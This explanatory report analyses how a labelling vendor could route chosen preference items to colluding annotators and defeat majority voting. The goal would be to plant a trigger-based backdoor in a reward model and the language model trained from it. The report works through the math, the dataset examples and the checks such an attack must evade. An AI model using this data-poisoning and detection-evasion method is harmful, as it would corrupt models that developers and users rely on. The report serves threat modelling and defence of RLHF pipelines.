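# How a labelling vendor can defeat majority voting by sending chosen items to colluding annotators

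## How outsourced labels are collected and combined

Many companies that train AI models buy the human judgements, or labels, that teach a model which of its outputs people prefer. The client is the organisation that buys the labels and trains a model on them, and the vendor is the firm that hires annotators to do the labelling and distributes the work among them. Any single annotator may be careless or dishonest, so clients often ask for labels from several annotators on the same item and combine them, in the simplest case by majority vote.

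A majority vote protects the client from a bad annotator as long as the others labelling the same item are honest, but voting does not ensure that they are. Someone at the vendor can choose who labels an item based on its content, which this report calls targeted routing. A few colluding annotators who have agreed in advance on a false label can then supply the whole majority on a few dozen items and leave the rest of the dataset clean. Under random assignment, where annotators are drawn without regard to an item's content, the colluders would rarely be assigned the same item.

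### One item's path to the reward model

Each item is usually a prompt with two candidate answers, and the annotator picks the better one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from such comparisons, Lambert explains that the client and vendor sign a contract and agree on a long document of instructions, with corner cases and priorities. The vendor plans its workforce weeks or months ahead and delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract of about $500,000. Clients expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Lambert also reports that some vendors did not deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action, so the two sides can have little trust in each other even when no attacker is involved.

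Few clients publish the details, but NVIDIA does. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how it collected a dataset of 40,476 comparisons. NVIDIA took prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and generated two answers to each prompt with two different models. It sent general, science and coding items to the vendor Scale AI, and multilingual items to a second vendor, Translated. Three to five annotators, working independently, scored each item from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and justified the score in a sentence or two.

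The researchers discarded any item for which an annotator had found neither answer valid. For each remaining item, they kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, they discarded the item; otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. For example, scores of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3 would be reduced to −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2. This final score is the consensus label, the single label that an aggregation rule derives from an item's several labels. The number of annotators who label the same item is its redundancy, r.

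The client then trains a reward model on the consensus labels. A reward model gives any answer a numerical score, and it stands in for the human judges when the client later trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. Lambert gives the standard form, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

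Equal scores give P = 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training minimises −ln P for the recorded preference, so each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, with a strength of 1 − P. If the better answer already leads by 2 points, a true label pushes with a strength of 0.12 and a false label with 0.88, about seven times as strong. This basic loss also does not include the vote behind the label, so a pair on which all three annotators agreed counts as much as one that split two to one.

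### How false preferences could plant a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model behave as an attacker wants when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some other feature. On other inputs, the model behaves normally.

Preference labels could teach such a rule in two steps. In the first, the colluding annotators handle items that contain the trigger by marking the answer an honest annotator would reject as the better one, for instance an answer that complies with a dangerous request. All other items keep their honest labels. The trigger is then the feature that best separates the pairs where the bad answer wins from the pairs where it loses, so a reward model can lower its loss by scoring bad answers higher when the trigger is present. In the second step, the client trains the language model against those scores, and the rule may pass into the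 model that people use. Either step can fail, and experiments are needed to find out how many false labels the first requires. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) studies backdoors of this kind.

The items also have to contain the trigger. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the client supplied both prompts and answers, so an attacker at a vendor in that position would have to choose a trigger that the material already contains. But vendors sometimes write part of the material. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which the vendor's annotators wrote 5.9% of the answers.

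### Majority vote, agreement and unanimity

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) defines majority voting as giving an item the label that the most annotators chose. If three annotators are each right with probability 0.9 and err independently, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Using three annotators instead of one therefore triples the labelling bill and cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

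Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Two annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 agree on a two-choice item with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Since two people tossing coins would agree on half of such items, researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. To screen individuals, a client or vendor can instead compare each person's labels with the consensus. With r = 3, an honest annotator of accuracy 0.9 matches the consensus, which includes their own vote, on 91% of items.

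In practice, agreement between annotators affects which labels are kept. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues report that a weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection. Clearer guidelines account for part of the rise, but the vendor also removed the annotations of people whom it did not trust or who kept disagreeing with the others. The vendor both distributed the items and ran much of the quality control. The researchers also filtered the data, and together they and the vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

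Unanimity filtering is stricter than a majority vote, because the client keeps an item only if all r annotators gave it the same label. With three honest annotators of accuracy 0.9, the client keeps about 73% of items (0.9³ + 0.1³), and only 0.14% of those have a wrong label. The client loses the other 27%, and hard or contested items are the most likely to be dropped. The rule in HelpSteer3-Preference is similar but looser, since it allows a spread of two points and can discard up to two dissenting scores before the spread is measured.

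### Dawid-Skene estimation

All of these rules give equal weight to every annotator who hasn't been removed. A better rule would give more weight to more accurate annotators, but the client usually doesn't know who they are because it has no answer key. Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this in 1979, and many later aggregation methods descend from theirs. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses the simplest form of their method, in which each annotator has a single accuracy p that applies to every item. A client can run it as follows.

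1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first estimate of its true label.
2. For each annotator, set p to the share of their labels that match the current estimates.
3. Estimate every item's label again, this time giving more weight to the votes of annotators with a higher p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the version that Gao and Zhou study, the estimates in step 3 are probabilities, so an item with mixed evidence counts partly for each label when the method updates p. The method never uses a known correct answer, so an annotator's estimated accuracy is a refined measure of how often they agree with other annotators.

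The weight in step 3 follows from Bayes's rule. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one before anybody votes. A vote for A by an annotator of accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as probable if A is truly better as it is if B is. When annotators err independently these ratios multiply, and their logarithms add, so each vote contributes

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

to the side it supports. This w is the annotator's reliability weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with the proof that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided that the voters err independently and the client knows each p.

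For p = 0.6 the weight is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and for p = 0.9 it is ln 9 ≈ 2.20, so one annotator of accuracy 0.9 outweighs five of accuracy 0.6 but not six. If one strong annotator votes for A and two weak ones vote for B, majority voting gives B, while the weighted vote gives A by 2.20 to 0.81, which corresponds to an 80% probability that A is right. An annotator with p = 0.5 has zero weight, and below 0.5 the weight is negative, so the vote counts for the opposite answer. A p of exactly 1 would give an infinite weight, so Gao and Zhou confine the estimate to a range slightly inside 0 and 1.

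Collusion violates both of the assumptions behind the formula. Colluding annotators do not err independently, and someone who answers honestly on most items and lies on a chosen few has no single accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the truly restrictive assumption in their setting. Gao and Zhou find that Dawid-Skene estimation can succeed when majority voting fails because most of the crowd is guessing, but that it is more sensitive than majority voting when its model of the annotators is wrong. Dawid-Skene does handle crude sabotage, since annotators who always contradict everyone else end up with low weights, as Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) point out in *Attack under Disguise*.

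### A worked example and the claim to test

The following figures describe a medium-sized labelling job with a small conspiracy inside it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Items, each a choice between two answers | 10,000 |
| Annotators | 100 |
| Redundancy, r | 3 |
| Labels per annotator | 300 |
| Accuracy of honest annotators | 0.9 |
| Triggered items | 50 |
| Colluding annotators | 5 |

The colluding annotators label ordinary items with the same 0.9 accuracy as honest ones, but all give the agreed false label on triggered items. Supplying all three labels for each of the 50 triggered items takes 150 labels, or 30 from each of the five colluders, a tenth of their work. Under majority voting, honest error would leave about 280 wrong consensus labels, so the 50 poisoned ones would be a minority of the mistakes.

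The job is about the size of HelpSteer2, which has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Two of the other figures, the accuracy of 0.9 and the 300 labels per annotator, are more favourable to the client than real data tend to be. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset with four annotators per pair and found that they disagreed about the better answer on roughly 39% of pairs, excluding those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Four independent annotators of accuracy 0.9 would disagree on 34%. Some of the observed disagreement is surely taste and not error, so "accuracy" is a simplification for preference data. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 annotators, so its three retained scores per item average fewer than 20 per person, and a client can learn much less about an annotator from 20 labels than from 300.

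Most published attacks on label aggregation give the attacker less control than a vendor would have in this scenario. Miao and colleagues let the attacker dictate the labels of a few recruited annotators, but not choose which items they receive. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, observe that earlier attacks assumed random assignment, and they let malicious annotators pick their own items. A vendor could also choose who else votes on those items. Li and Yu write q for the probability that a given annotator labels a given item. Random assignment gives an annotator the same q for every item, while targeted routing makes q depend on the item's content.

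The claim is that a vendor can use this control to defeat the client's redundancy and plant a backdoor. It holds only if all six of these premises do:

1. The vendor controls assignment. Neither the client nor a random draw decides who labels which item.
2. The vendor can recognise the triggered items before it hands them out.
3. The colluding annotators fill the vote on those items. Two places out of three win a majority, and a false label needs all three to pass a unanimity filter.
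4. The client's aggregation rule turns the false votes into the consensus label, even if it filters on agreement or weights votes by estimated accuracy.
5. Some 50 false consensus labels among 10,000 are enough to change the model's behaviour on the trigger.
6. The client's checks miss the attack, both in the labels and in the assignment record, the log of which annotator received which item.

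## Who decides which annotator sees which item

Assigning items to annotators by content is targeted routing when whoever distributes the work does it to give colluding annotators the items to be poisoned. In the worked example, an annotator who labels 300 of 10,000 items under random assignment has a 3% chance of labelling any given item. Under targeted routing, each of the five colluders labels 30 of the 50 triggered items (60%) and 270 of the other 9,950 (2.7%). Each colluder still labels 300 items, the same as every other annotator, so only the mix of items differs.

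The attack requires both routing items by content and colluding annotators to receive them. Routing by content is not an attack on its own, and vendors have good reasons to do it, since a French item should go to someone who reads French.

### Self-selection, forgery and collusion by chance

On some platforms annotators pick their own items. Encord's *Tasker Quick Start*, a guide to one such labelling tool, tells annotators that they can search, sort and filter the task queue. Colluders could find triggered items that way without a vendor's help. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, warn that self-selection lets a malicious group converge on one task and all give the same answer. One remedy they suggest is for the platform to route workers to tasks, but this doesn't help if the attacker controls the routing.

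A dispatcher is also a stronger attacker than annotators who pick their own items, because it can keep honest people away from an item. Annotators who pick their own items can only add their votes to those of any honest people who label the same item. Theoretical papers tend to place the strongest attackers in other settings. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) consider both assigned and self-selected work, and they regard sophisticated adversaries as most relevant to public systems where people choose what to rate.

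A vendor could also give the client the same false consensus label without colluding annotators, by making up the labels or having one person answer through three accounts. The assignment record would then be false. Under targeted routing, three real people label each item, so an accurate record would show the same few people repeatedly assigned together to triggered items. Checks on the record are therefore much less effective against forged identities.

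Finally, annotators may agree on a false label and then take whatever items they are given. They need no accomplice at the vendor, but they get the same item only by chance.

### Who runs the queue

The attack assumes, first, that the vendor decides which annotator sees which item. Much of the public evidence on assignment comes from one company, Scale AI. The most detailed account, its *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, is old and describes a job for OpenAI, which wanted human preferences for fine-tuning GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, because its model was training on the answers as they came in. To maintain quality, Scale AI mixed in benchmark tasks, which looked like ordinary items but had known answers. Scale AI chose the trusted annotators whose agreement determined those answers. When its software detected a possible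 drop in an annotator's quality, it sent that person more benchmarks.

Scale AI could already decide what kind of item each annotator saw next. Targeted routing needs the same sort of control, applied to different items for a different purpose. OpenAI had its own check, a small sample labelled by its researchers, but Scale AI ran the daily job that sent the sample to annotators and compared the results.

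Outlier is a platform that connects freelance contributors with AI training projects. Its *Testing Other Features* (2026) describes a matching system under test that considers contributors' expertise, recent feedback on their submissions, and the types of work they have done well. Outlier's *Your Expertise, Your Choice* presents a marketplace where contributors can select projects instead of relying only on automatic matching, although Outlier says they see only projects that fit their verified capabilities. Choosing a project is also different from choosing items within it.

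The attacker could be a single employee of the vendor rather than the company itself. A job advertisement from Scale AI, reposted on a jobs site, describes an "allocation team" that matches contributors with work they are qualified for. An employee with access to the matching rules might need only the annotators' cooperation.

Other arrangements take this control away from the vendor. In SageMaker Ground Truth, a labelling service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, a client can use a public crowd, its own staff or a vendor's staff. SageMaker sends the tasks to the workers in every case, according to AWS's *Workforces*. A vendor might still influence who is working when certain items go out, but it would find it harder to put three chosen people on one item. AWS has since closed Ground Truth to new customers, according to its *Annotation consolidation*.

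Clarifai's *Tasks* describes a system that assigns every item to a set number of workers when someone creates the labelling task. A client that creates the task itself could settle the assignments before the vendor's staff see anything. Researchers sometimes assign items at random themselves. For the test data in *MER 2026* (2026), a challenge on recognising emotions in video, the organisers hired five annotators and randomly selected three of them for each item. Premise 1 is therefore true of only some contracts, and a client can find out whether it is true of its own.

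### What the client learns about the annotators

A client that leaves assignment to the vendor could look for odd patterns afterwards, but only if it knows who labelled what. Scale AI's *Get a Task*, the published format in which a client retrieves finished work, has fields for the project, the batch, the creation and completion times, and the annotations, but no dedicated field identifying the annotator. Free-form metadata could include that information, and so might the optional annotation details that a client can request. Scale AI also gives each annotation an identifier, but it doesn't show who made the annotation.

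Vendors do sometimes reveal this. Scale AI's *Get Contributor Metrics* documents a different product, in which a client can look up figures for an individual contributor by ID. *The worker object*, from the documentation of the labelling platform super.AI, lists a unique ID, a type and an email address for each worker a customer adds.

A client who can see each vote may still not know who cast it. In Scale AI's *Rapid*, the consensus pipeline collects three responses to each task and merges them automatically, and the client can inspect all three in production batches. *Using Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth for Crowdsourcing* (2025), a user's account of the AWS service, likewise reports that the output file keeps every individual response beside the final label. Three matching votes from colluders look the same as three from honest annotators unless each vote comes with a stable identifier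 that the client can follow from item to item.

HelpSteer3-Preference illustrates how little contact a client can have with its annotators. Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed the annotators, obtained their consent and carried out the ethical review. Wang and colleagues report mostly geographic information about the annotators' identities. They came from 77 countries and regions, and 57.3% of those on the general items were in the United States. The researchers also noticed that scores from Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from Translated clustered around "about equal". They guessed that Scale AI might train its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. A client that has to guess what instructions its annotators received is not well placed to notice which annotator received which item.

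The vendor vets its own annotators. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes an assessment of each contributor's skill, integrity and fit. This may well catch a dishonest annotator acting alone, but it offers less protection if the dishonest person works in the office that runs the assessment.

### How the vendor could recognise triggered items

The second premise is easier to satisfy. Even if the client writes the prompts, the vendor has to show them to annotators, so its systems hold the full text before anybody labels it. An ordinary text search can find a word or phrase, and the vendor may already sort items by broader features, such as subject or language. Lasecki and colleagues discuss dividing a task into pieces so that no worker sees the whole, but note that this can spoil tasks that depend on context. Comparing two answers is such a task, and the vendor would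 hold all the pieces anyway.

When the client writes the material, the worked example requires a trigger that already occurs in 50 of 10,000 items, or 0.5%. Features of roughly that frequency are common. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, 1.1% of the 8,857 coding items, or about 97, are in the programming language Rust. But the trigger also has to occur in items with a pair of answers worth mislabelling. Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before annotation, and their guidelines told annotators to flag and skip any remaining requests for unsafe content, even those framed as fiction. An attacker who wanted a model to comply with dangerous requests would therefore have found few suitable items there. A client buying labels to teach a model what to refuse, however, has to send such items.

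When the vendor writes the prompts, an accomplice who wrote the trigger into an item already knows which item it is. The attacker can also decide how many triggered items exist. Vendors sell this kind of work, and the project types in Scale AI's format include prompt generation and preference ranking with rewritten answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a preference dataset that includes annotator-written prompts in order to capture what people in different countries actually ask. Clients have good reasons to want such prompts, but buying them means giving up some control over the content.

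### How many votes there are to capture

The third premise is that colluders fill the vote, and how hard that is depends on how many labels the client buys. That number varies a great deal across published datasets. *MER 2026* supplies two training sets of preferences between descriptions of emotion. The smaller has 574 items with majority-voted labels, and the larger has 2,096 items, each labelled by a single annotator. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four labels per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. For training, however, the paper keeps one of the four at random to imitate what it calls typical data collection for learning from human feedback.

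At the high end, *HPSv3* (2025), a paper on image preferences, had 9 to 19 people score each image. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled, although it was built to preserve individual preferences rather than merge them.

| Dataset or service | Labels per item | Colluders needed to decide the label |
|---|---|---|
| *MER 2026*, larger training set | 1 | 1 |
| Scale AI's GPT-2 work for OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
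| Scale AI's *Rapid*, consensus pipeline | 3 | 2 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 | 3, to fill the three retained scores |
| MultiPref, by majority vote | 4 | 3 (2 can force a tie) |
| Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts | at least 10 | 6 or more, if a client took a majority |
| *HPSv3* | 9 to 19 | 5 to 10, by simple majority |

If the client buys only one label per item, there is no vote, so a single colluder can decide the label. Routing still matters, because five colluders among 100 annotators would receive only about 5% of the triggered items by chance.

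In Scale AI's standard pipeline in *Rapid*, one annotator attempts the task and a reviewer approves or corrects the result, rather than each casting a vote. The reviewer can overwrite an honest answer, so the attacker needs to choose only the reviewer. MultiPref's design is harder to defeat than you would expect from four labels. Two come from experts and two from crowdworkers, so an attacker who controlled only one group could reach a tie but not a majority.

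### Whether annotators would take part

The attack needs willing annotators, and the best available evidence on willingness is an experiment by Lasecki and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They posted two tasks under different names. The "target" task asked workers to type the text in an image. The "attack" task sent workers to the target task and told them what to do there. Each task paid $0.05. In total, 1,140 people took part, with at least 140 in each condition.

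In the baseline condition, workers only had to complete the target task and report back, and 73.8% did so. Other workers saw an ambiguous scrawl of the word "fun" and were told to type "sun". Of these, 75.0% returned as asked, so the extra instruction did not lower the return rate. It also changed the most common answer from "gun" to "sun". The researchers then showed workers a clearly legible "length" and again told them to type "sun". Significantly fewer workers returned, and 28% of those who saw the word typed the false answer.

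The researchers also asked workers to copy out the details of a credit card. The share who sent the details back was 62.1% when the card was obviously fake and 32.8% when they were shown a photograph of a realistic one.

If 28% of a vendor's annotators would agree to collude, someone who needed five colluders would have to approach about 18 people, and any of the 13 who refused could report it. Some workers in the study contacted the researchers about the attack task. Recruiting strangers is therefore feasible but risky, and a vendor's employee would do better to approach people they already knew.

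The ambiguous image may be closer to preference labelling, where the better answer is often debatable. A dishonest manager could present the false label as a project guideline, and if annotators believed this, they would vote together without knowing they were part of an attack.

The figures don't apply directly to a vendor. The workers were anonymous, only a mistyped word was at stake, and nobody had to keep up a deception through weeks of otherwise honest work. Lasecki and colleagues did not establish why people joined or refused, and they suggest that different pay might have changed the result. The platform they used, Amazon Mechanical Turk, stopped accepting completed tasks on September 30, 2026.

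A limited search found no documented case of a labelling vendor sending chosen items to colluding annotators. Other kinds of collusion are well documented. Jagabathula and colleagues cite studies of paid malicious crowdsourcing campaigns and of groups who jointly targeted products on Amazon, but those people worked through open websites, not a vendor's queue. The lack of a known case is some reason to think the attack is rare, but not a strong one, because a client that never learns who labelled what would be unlikely to discover it.

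### The specialist queue

Suppose a client sends a vendor 50 medical prompts among 10,000 items and asks for three labels on each from qualified doctors. If the vendor has five doctors, each will label 60% of the medical prompts on average and few of the other items. The five colluders in the worked example show the same pattern, so the client can't use the assignment record to distinguish the two cases.

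This kind of queue is common. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the vendors had to find people with relevant degrees for the science items, software engineering experience for the coding items and language fluency for the multilingual items. Some of these queues must have been small. Polish accounts for 2.2% of the 8,063 multilingual items, or about 177, and only people who read Polish could label them.

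One way to distinguish specialist routing from targeted routing is to compare the assignments with the rule the client agreed to. If the vendor has 20 doctors and the same five receive every medical prompt that contains a certain phrase, something other than medical knowledge determines who gets those prompts. This works only when the pool of specialists is larger than the group of colluders.

When the pool has only five doctors, an attacker who decides who counts as a doctor can fill it with colluders. Even a fair draw of three from the five would then always return three colluders, so the attacker can follow the rule exactly and there may be no violation to find.

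## What random assignment contributes to a majority vote

Random assignment helps only when most people in the pool are honest, so a fair draw from five colluding doctors gives no protection. When most of the pool is honest, random assignment provides a condition that the usual argument for majority voting takes for granted.

That argument rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Kohli (2026) states the modern version in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: if every voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes more accurate as voters are added and approaches certainty. Independence means that one annotator's mistake on an item does not make another annotator more likely to repeat it.

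The other condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the people who vote on a particular item must be more likely than not to label it correctly. An annotator's accuracy is an average over many items, so it is a poor guide to a single item if someone chose the annotator specifically for that item.

Either condition can fail without the other. Two annotators who copy from each other break independence even if random assignment put them on the same item. A vendor could break the second condition without any conspiracy among the annotators. Suppose it knows from past work which annotators tend to prefer the answer the attacker wants, and it sends the triggered items to three of them. Each judges alone and in good faith, but by the client's standard each is wrong on 70% of these items. The majority is then wrong on 78% of them (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³). When a vendor routes items to colluding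 annotators, both conditions fail.

### The worked example under a fair draw

There are 161,700 ways to pick three annotators from 100. The five colluders form ten pairs, each of which can be joined by any of the 95 honest annotators, so 950 sets contain two colluders. Another ten contain three. Random assignment therefore gives the colluders a majority on 960/161,700 = 0.59% of items. Across the 50 triggered items, they would have a majority on 0.3 on average, with about a 74% chance of having none.

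The false label can also win with help from honest mistakes.

| Colluders among the three | Share of draws | Chance that the false label wins | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 19% | 2.6% |
| 2 or 3 | 0.59% | 100% | 0.6% |
| All draws | 100% | | 5.6% |

The 19% in the second row is the chance that at least one of two honest annotators errs (1 − 0.9²). International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a contractor's account of sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. Majority voting works fairly well against a lone saboteur like this, since two honest colleagues outvote them about four times out of five.

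Under random assignment, the false label wins on about 3 of the 50 triggered items, compared with 1.4 if nobody colluded and all 50 under targeted routing.

The gap arises because random assignment limits how often colluders vote on a triggered item. A randomly drawn annotator gives such an item the false label with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145. Collusion therefore lowers average accuracy on these items only from 0.9 to 0.855, which a majority vote can tolerate. Under targeted routing, all the annotators who vote on a triggered item are colluders, so their accuracy is zero.

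Random assignment stops the colluders from choosing which items they control. They still hold a majority on about 59 of the 10,000 items, which is more than the 50 they want. But those 59 are scattered over the dataset, so lying on them would add noise without teaching a model any rule about the trigger.

The protection random assignment gives depends on the size of the pool. If only 20 doctors can label the triggered items and the five colluders are among them, a fair draw gives the colluders a majority on 14% of these items (160 of 1,140 possible sets of three). Counting honest mistakes, the false label wins on 24%, or 12 of 50. A client therefore needs to ask how many people were in the draw, even if the vendor assigns items at random.

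### Why more labels from the same vendor help so little

A buyer who doubts a majority vote will naturally buy more votes. This works well when r = 5 and annotators are drawn at random, as the jury theorem predicts. The chance of a colluding majority falls to 45,126 in 75,287,520, or about 0.06%, and the false label wins on 2.3% of triggered items, which is about one item in the whole job.

Against a vendor that routes items, the same purchase achieves almost nothing.

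| | r = 3 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the client buys | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Random assignment: share of items with a colluding majority | 0.59% | 0.06% |
| Random assignment: triggered items with the false label | 2.8 of 50 | 1.2 of 50 |
| Targeted routing: triggered items with the false label | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Colluding labels needed for a majority on all 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Colluding labels needed for unanimity on all 50 | 150 | 250 |

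The client pays for 20,000 extra labels, while the vendor needs 50 more false ones to keep its majorities. Three colluders on an item win the vote, and five make it unanimous. The colluders don't stand out more than before, because each annotator now labels 500 items instead of 300, and the 250 false labels needed for unanimity are still a tenth of the colluders' work.

Raising r weakens this attack only when the vendor has too few colluders to form a majority. At r = 9, five colluders can outvote the four honest annotators. At r = 11, the five face six honest annotators, but they still win whenever at least one of the six makes a mistake, which happens on 47% of items. The client is then paying for 110,000 labels, and the vendor can restore its majority by recruiting one more colluder.

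The extra labels add so little protection because the vendor chooses who gives all of them. The jury theorem also implies that when the people voting on an item are more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely. In the earlier example of annotators chosen for their honest opinions, going from three annotators to five raises the share of false labels from 78% to 84%. An extra label adds protection if it comes from somebody the vendor did not choose.

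### Limiting how often the same people meet

A client might hope to improve on random assignment by planning which annotators label the same items. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) studies a similar problem in a cluster of computers that train one model together. At every step, a central server splits a batch of training data into portions, sends each portion to several machines, and takes the majority of the results they return. Honest machines return identical results, so unlike human annotators they never outvote the correct result by accident. The attacker knows the whole assignment plan and picks which machines to corrupt.

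With 15 machines and r = 3, two earlier schemes, DETOX and DRACO, divide the machines into five fixed groups of three, and every machine in a group does the same work. An attacker who corrupts two machines in one group controls that group's 20% share of the batch.

ByzShield splits the batch into 25 portions and gives five to each machine. It assigns them using a set of Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, so no two machines share more than one portion. Two corrupted machines can therefore outvote the third on at most one portion, or 4% of the batch.

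If the two corrupted machines were a random pair, the average loss would be 2.9% of the batch under either plan. Fixed groups are dangerous because an attacker who knows them can choose two machines from the same group. A labelling vendor whose annotators label batches in fixed teams of three has the same weakness, since an outsider would need to bribe only two members of one team.

The advantage shrinks as the number of attackers grows. With three corrupted machines, ByzShield loses 12% of the batch and the grouped plan loses 20%. With five, they lose 32% and 40%. With six, ByzShield loses 48%, more than the 40% that attackers could corrupt if the machines did no redundant work.

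In one experiment with 25 machines, r = 5 and nine attackers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found that the attackers won 60% of the majority votes under DETOX, and the trained image classifier scored 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Under ByzShield, the attackers won 36% of the votes and the model still learned.

This protection assumes an honest server. The attacker can choose the machines but not which data they share. A labelling vendor is in the server's position, so the protection fails even if the vendor exactly follows a plan that distributes the items evenly.

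In the worked example, each item goes to three annotators, who form three pairs, so 10,000 items produce 30,000 pairings across 4,950 possible pairs. In a perfectly even plan, every pair would share about six items. Five colluders form ten pairs, so they would hold two of the three votes on roughly 60 items. If someone assigns the items without looking at their content, those 60 will include an average of about 0.3 triggered items. A vendor that chooses the assignments can include all 50.

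A count of how often annotators labelled the same items would then look normal. Limiting this overlap caps the number of items whose majority vote colluders can control, but the cap is too high to stop the attack. It matters more that the random assignment doesn't depend on what the items contain.

### Coordinating by item number

Colluders who are assigned the same item also have to know to lie about it. They can tell from some feature of the item that they can all see, without contacting each other at the time. In an example from *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017), that feature is the item's number.

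Liu and Chen study how to pay annotators when nobody has an answer key. Peer prediction pays people according to how their answers compare with those of others. In the version they use, two annotators who agree on a shared item score 1. The scheme then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them gives each answer on other items. This stops the laziest form of collusion, in which everyone gives the same answer to every item. These annotators always agree, but the deduction is also 1, so they earn no bonus. Two honest annotators of accuracy 0.9, on items where both answers are equally common, would agree 82% of the time. Their deduction would be 0.5, so they would score 0.32 on average.

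Suppose the annotators agree to answer −1 on odd-numbered items and +1 on even-numbered ones. Their answers always match, and the deduction is 0.5 because each answer appears half the time. They earn 0.5, the highest score the scheme allows, without reading the items.

Liu and Chen propose assigning items at random and add that the client can shuffle item and worker identifiers. If two workers see the same item under different numbers, they cannot use the number as a signal.

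A trigger can serve the same purpose as an item number, but the client cannot remove it by shuffling because it is in the text that annotators have to read. The remaining part of the remedy is to keep the colluders from being assigned the same item. Liu and Chen can rely on this because the client assigns the work in their model.

### When honest annotators share a source

Annotators' labels are often not independent, even when nobody wants a false label. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, point out that if two of three annotators always submit the same answer, their answer always wins the majority vote. The two may have worked together, one may have copied the other, or one person may hold both accounts. In the worked example, an item labelled by an honest annotator, someone who copied from that annotator and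 a third person has an error rate of 10%, the same as with a single annotator, instead of 2.8%.

People collude to save effort. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, obtained product ratings from a large online retailer, in which 123 participants had scored 20 tasks from 1 to 10. Thirty-six participants later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people. The researchers assume that one member of each group did the rating and the others copied it with small changes to avoid detection. In a small extract from the data, three colluders all gave one task a 5, while two independent raters gave it a 2 and a 3. The mean is 3.3 if the group counts as one rater, but 4.0 if each member counts separately. The researchers say their data overstate how common collusion is. Because the colluders were identified by their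 own confessions, the sample probably contains few false accusations.

Random assignment protects against small groups like these, as it does against five colluders, because their members are rarely assigned the same item. It protects much less against a source that a large part of the workforce consults, and language models are now the obvious candidate. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their work for using AI. According to International Business Times, one of the workers interviewed said that colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, a firm that supplied some of the contractors, said that it prohibits the practice and removes anyone it catches.

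Estimates of how often crowd workers use AI vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task, but cautioned that the figure might not carry over to tasks less suited to such models. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports lower rates. When asked directly, 11.31% of workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, said they had used AI on a submission at least once. Among regular ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories, AI assistance appeared in only about 1% of submissions. Neither study looked at paid preference labelling, where a model can do the tedious work of comparing two long answers in seconds.

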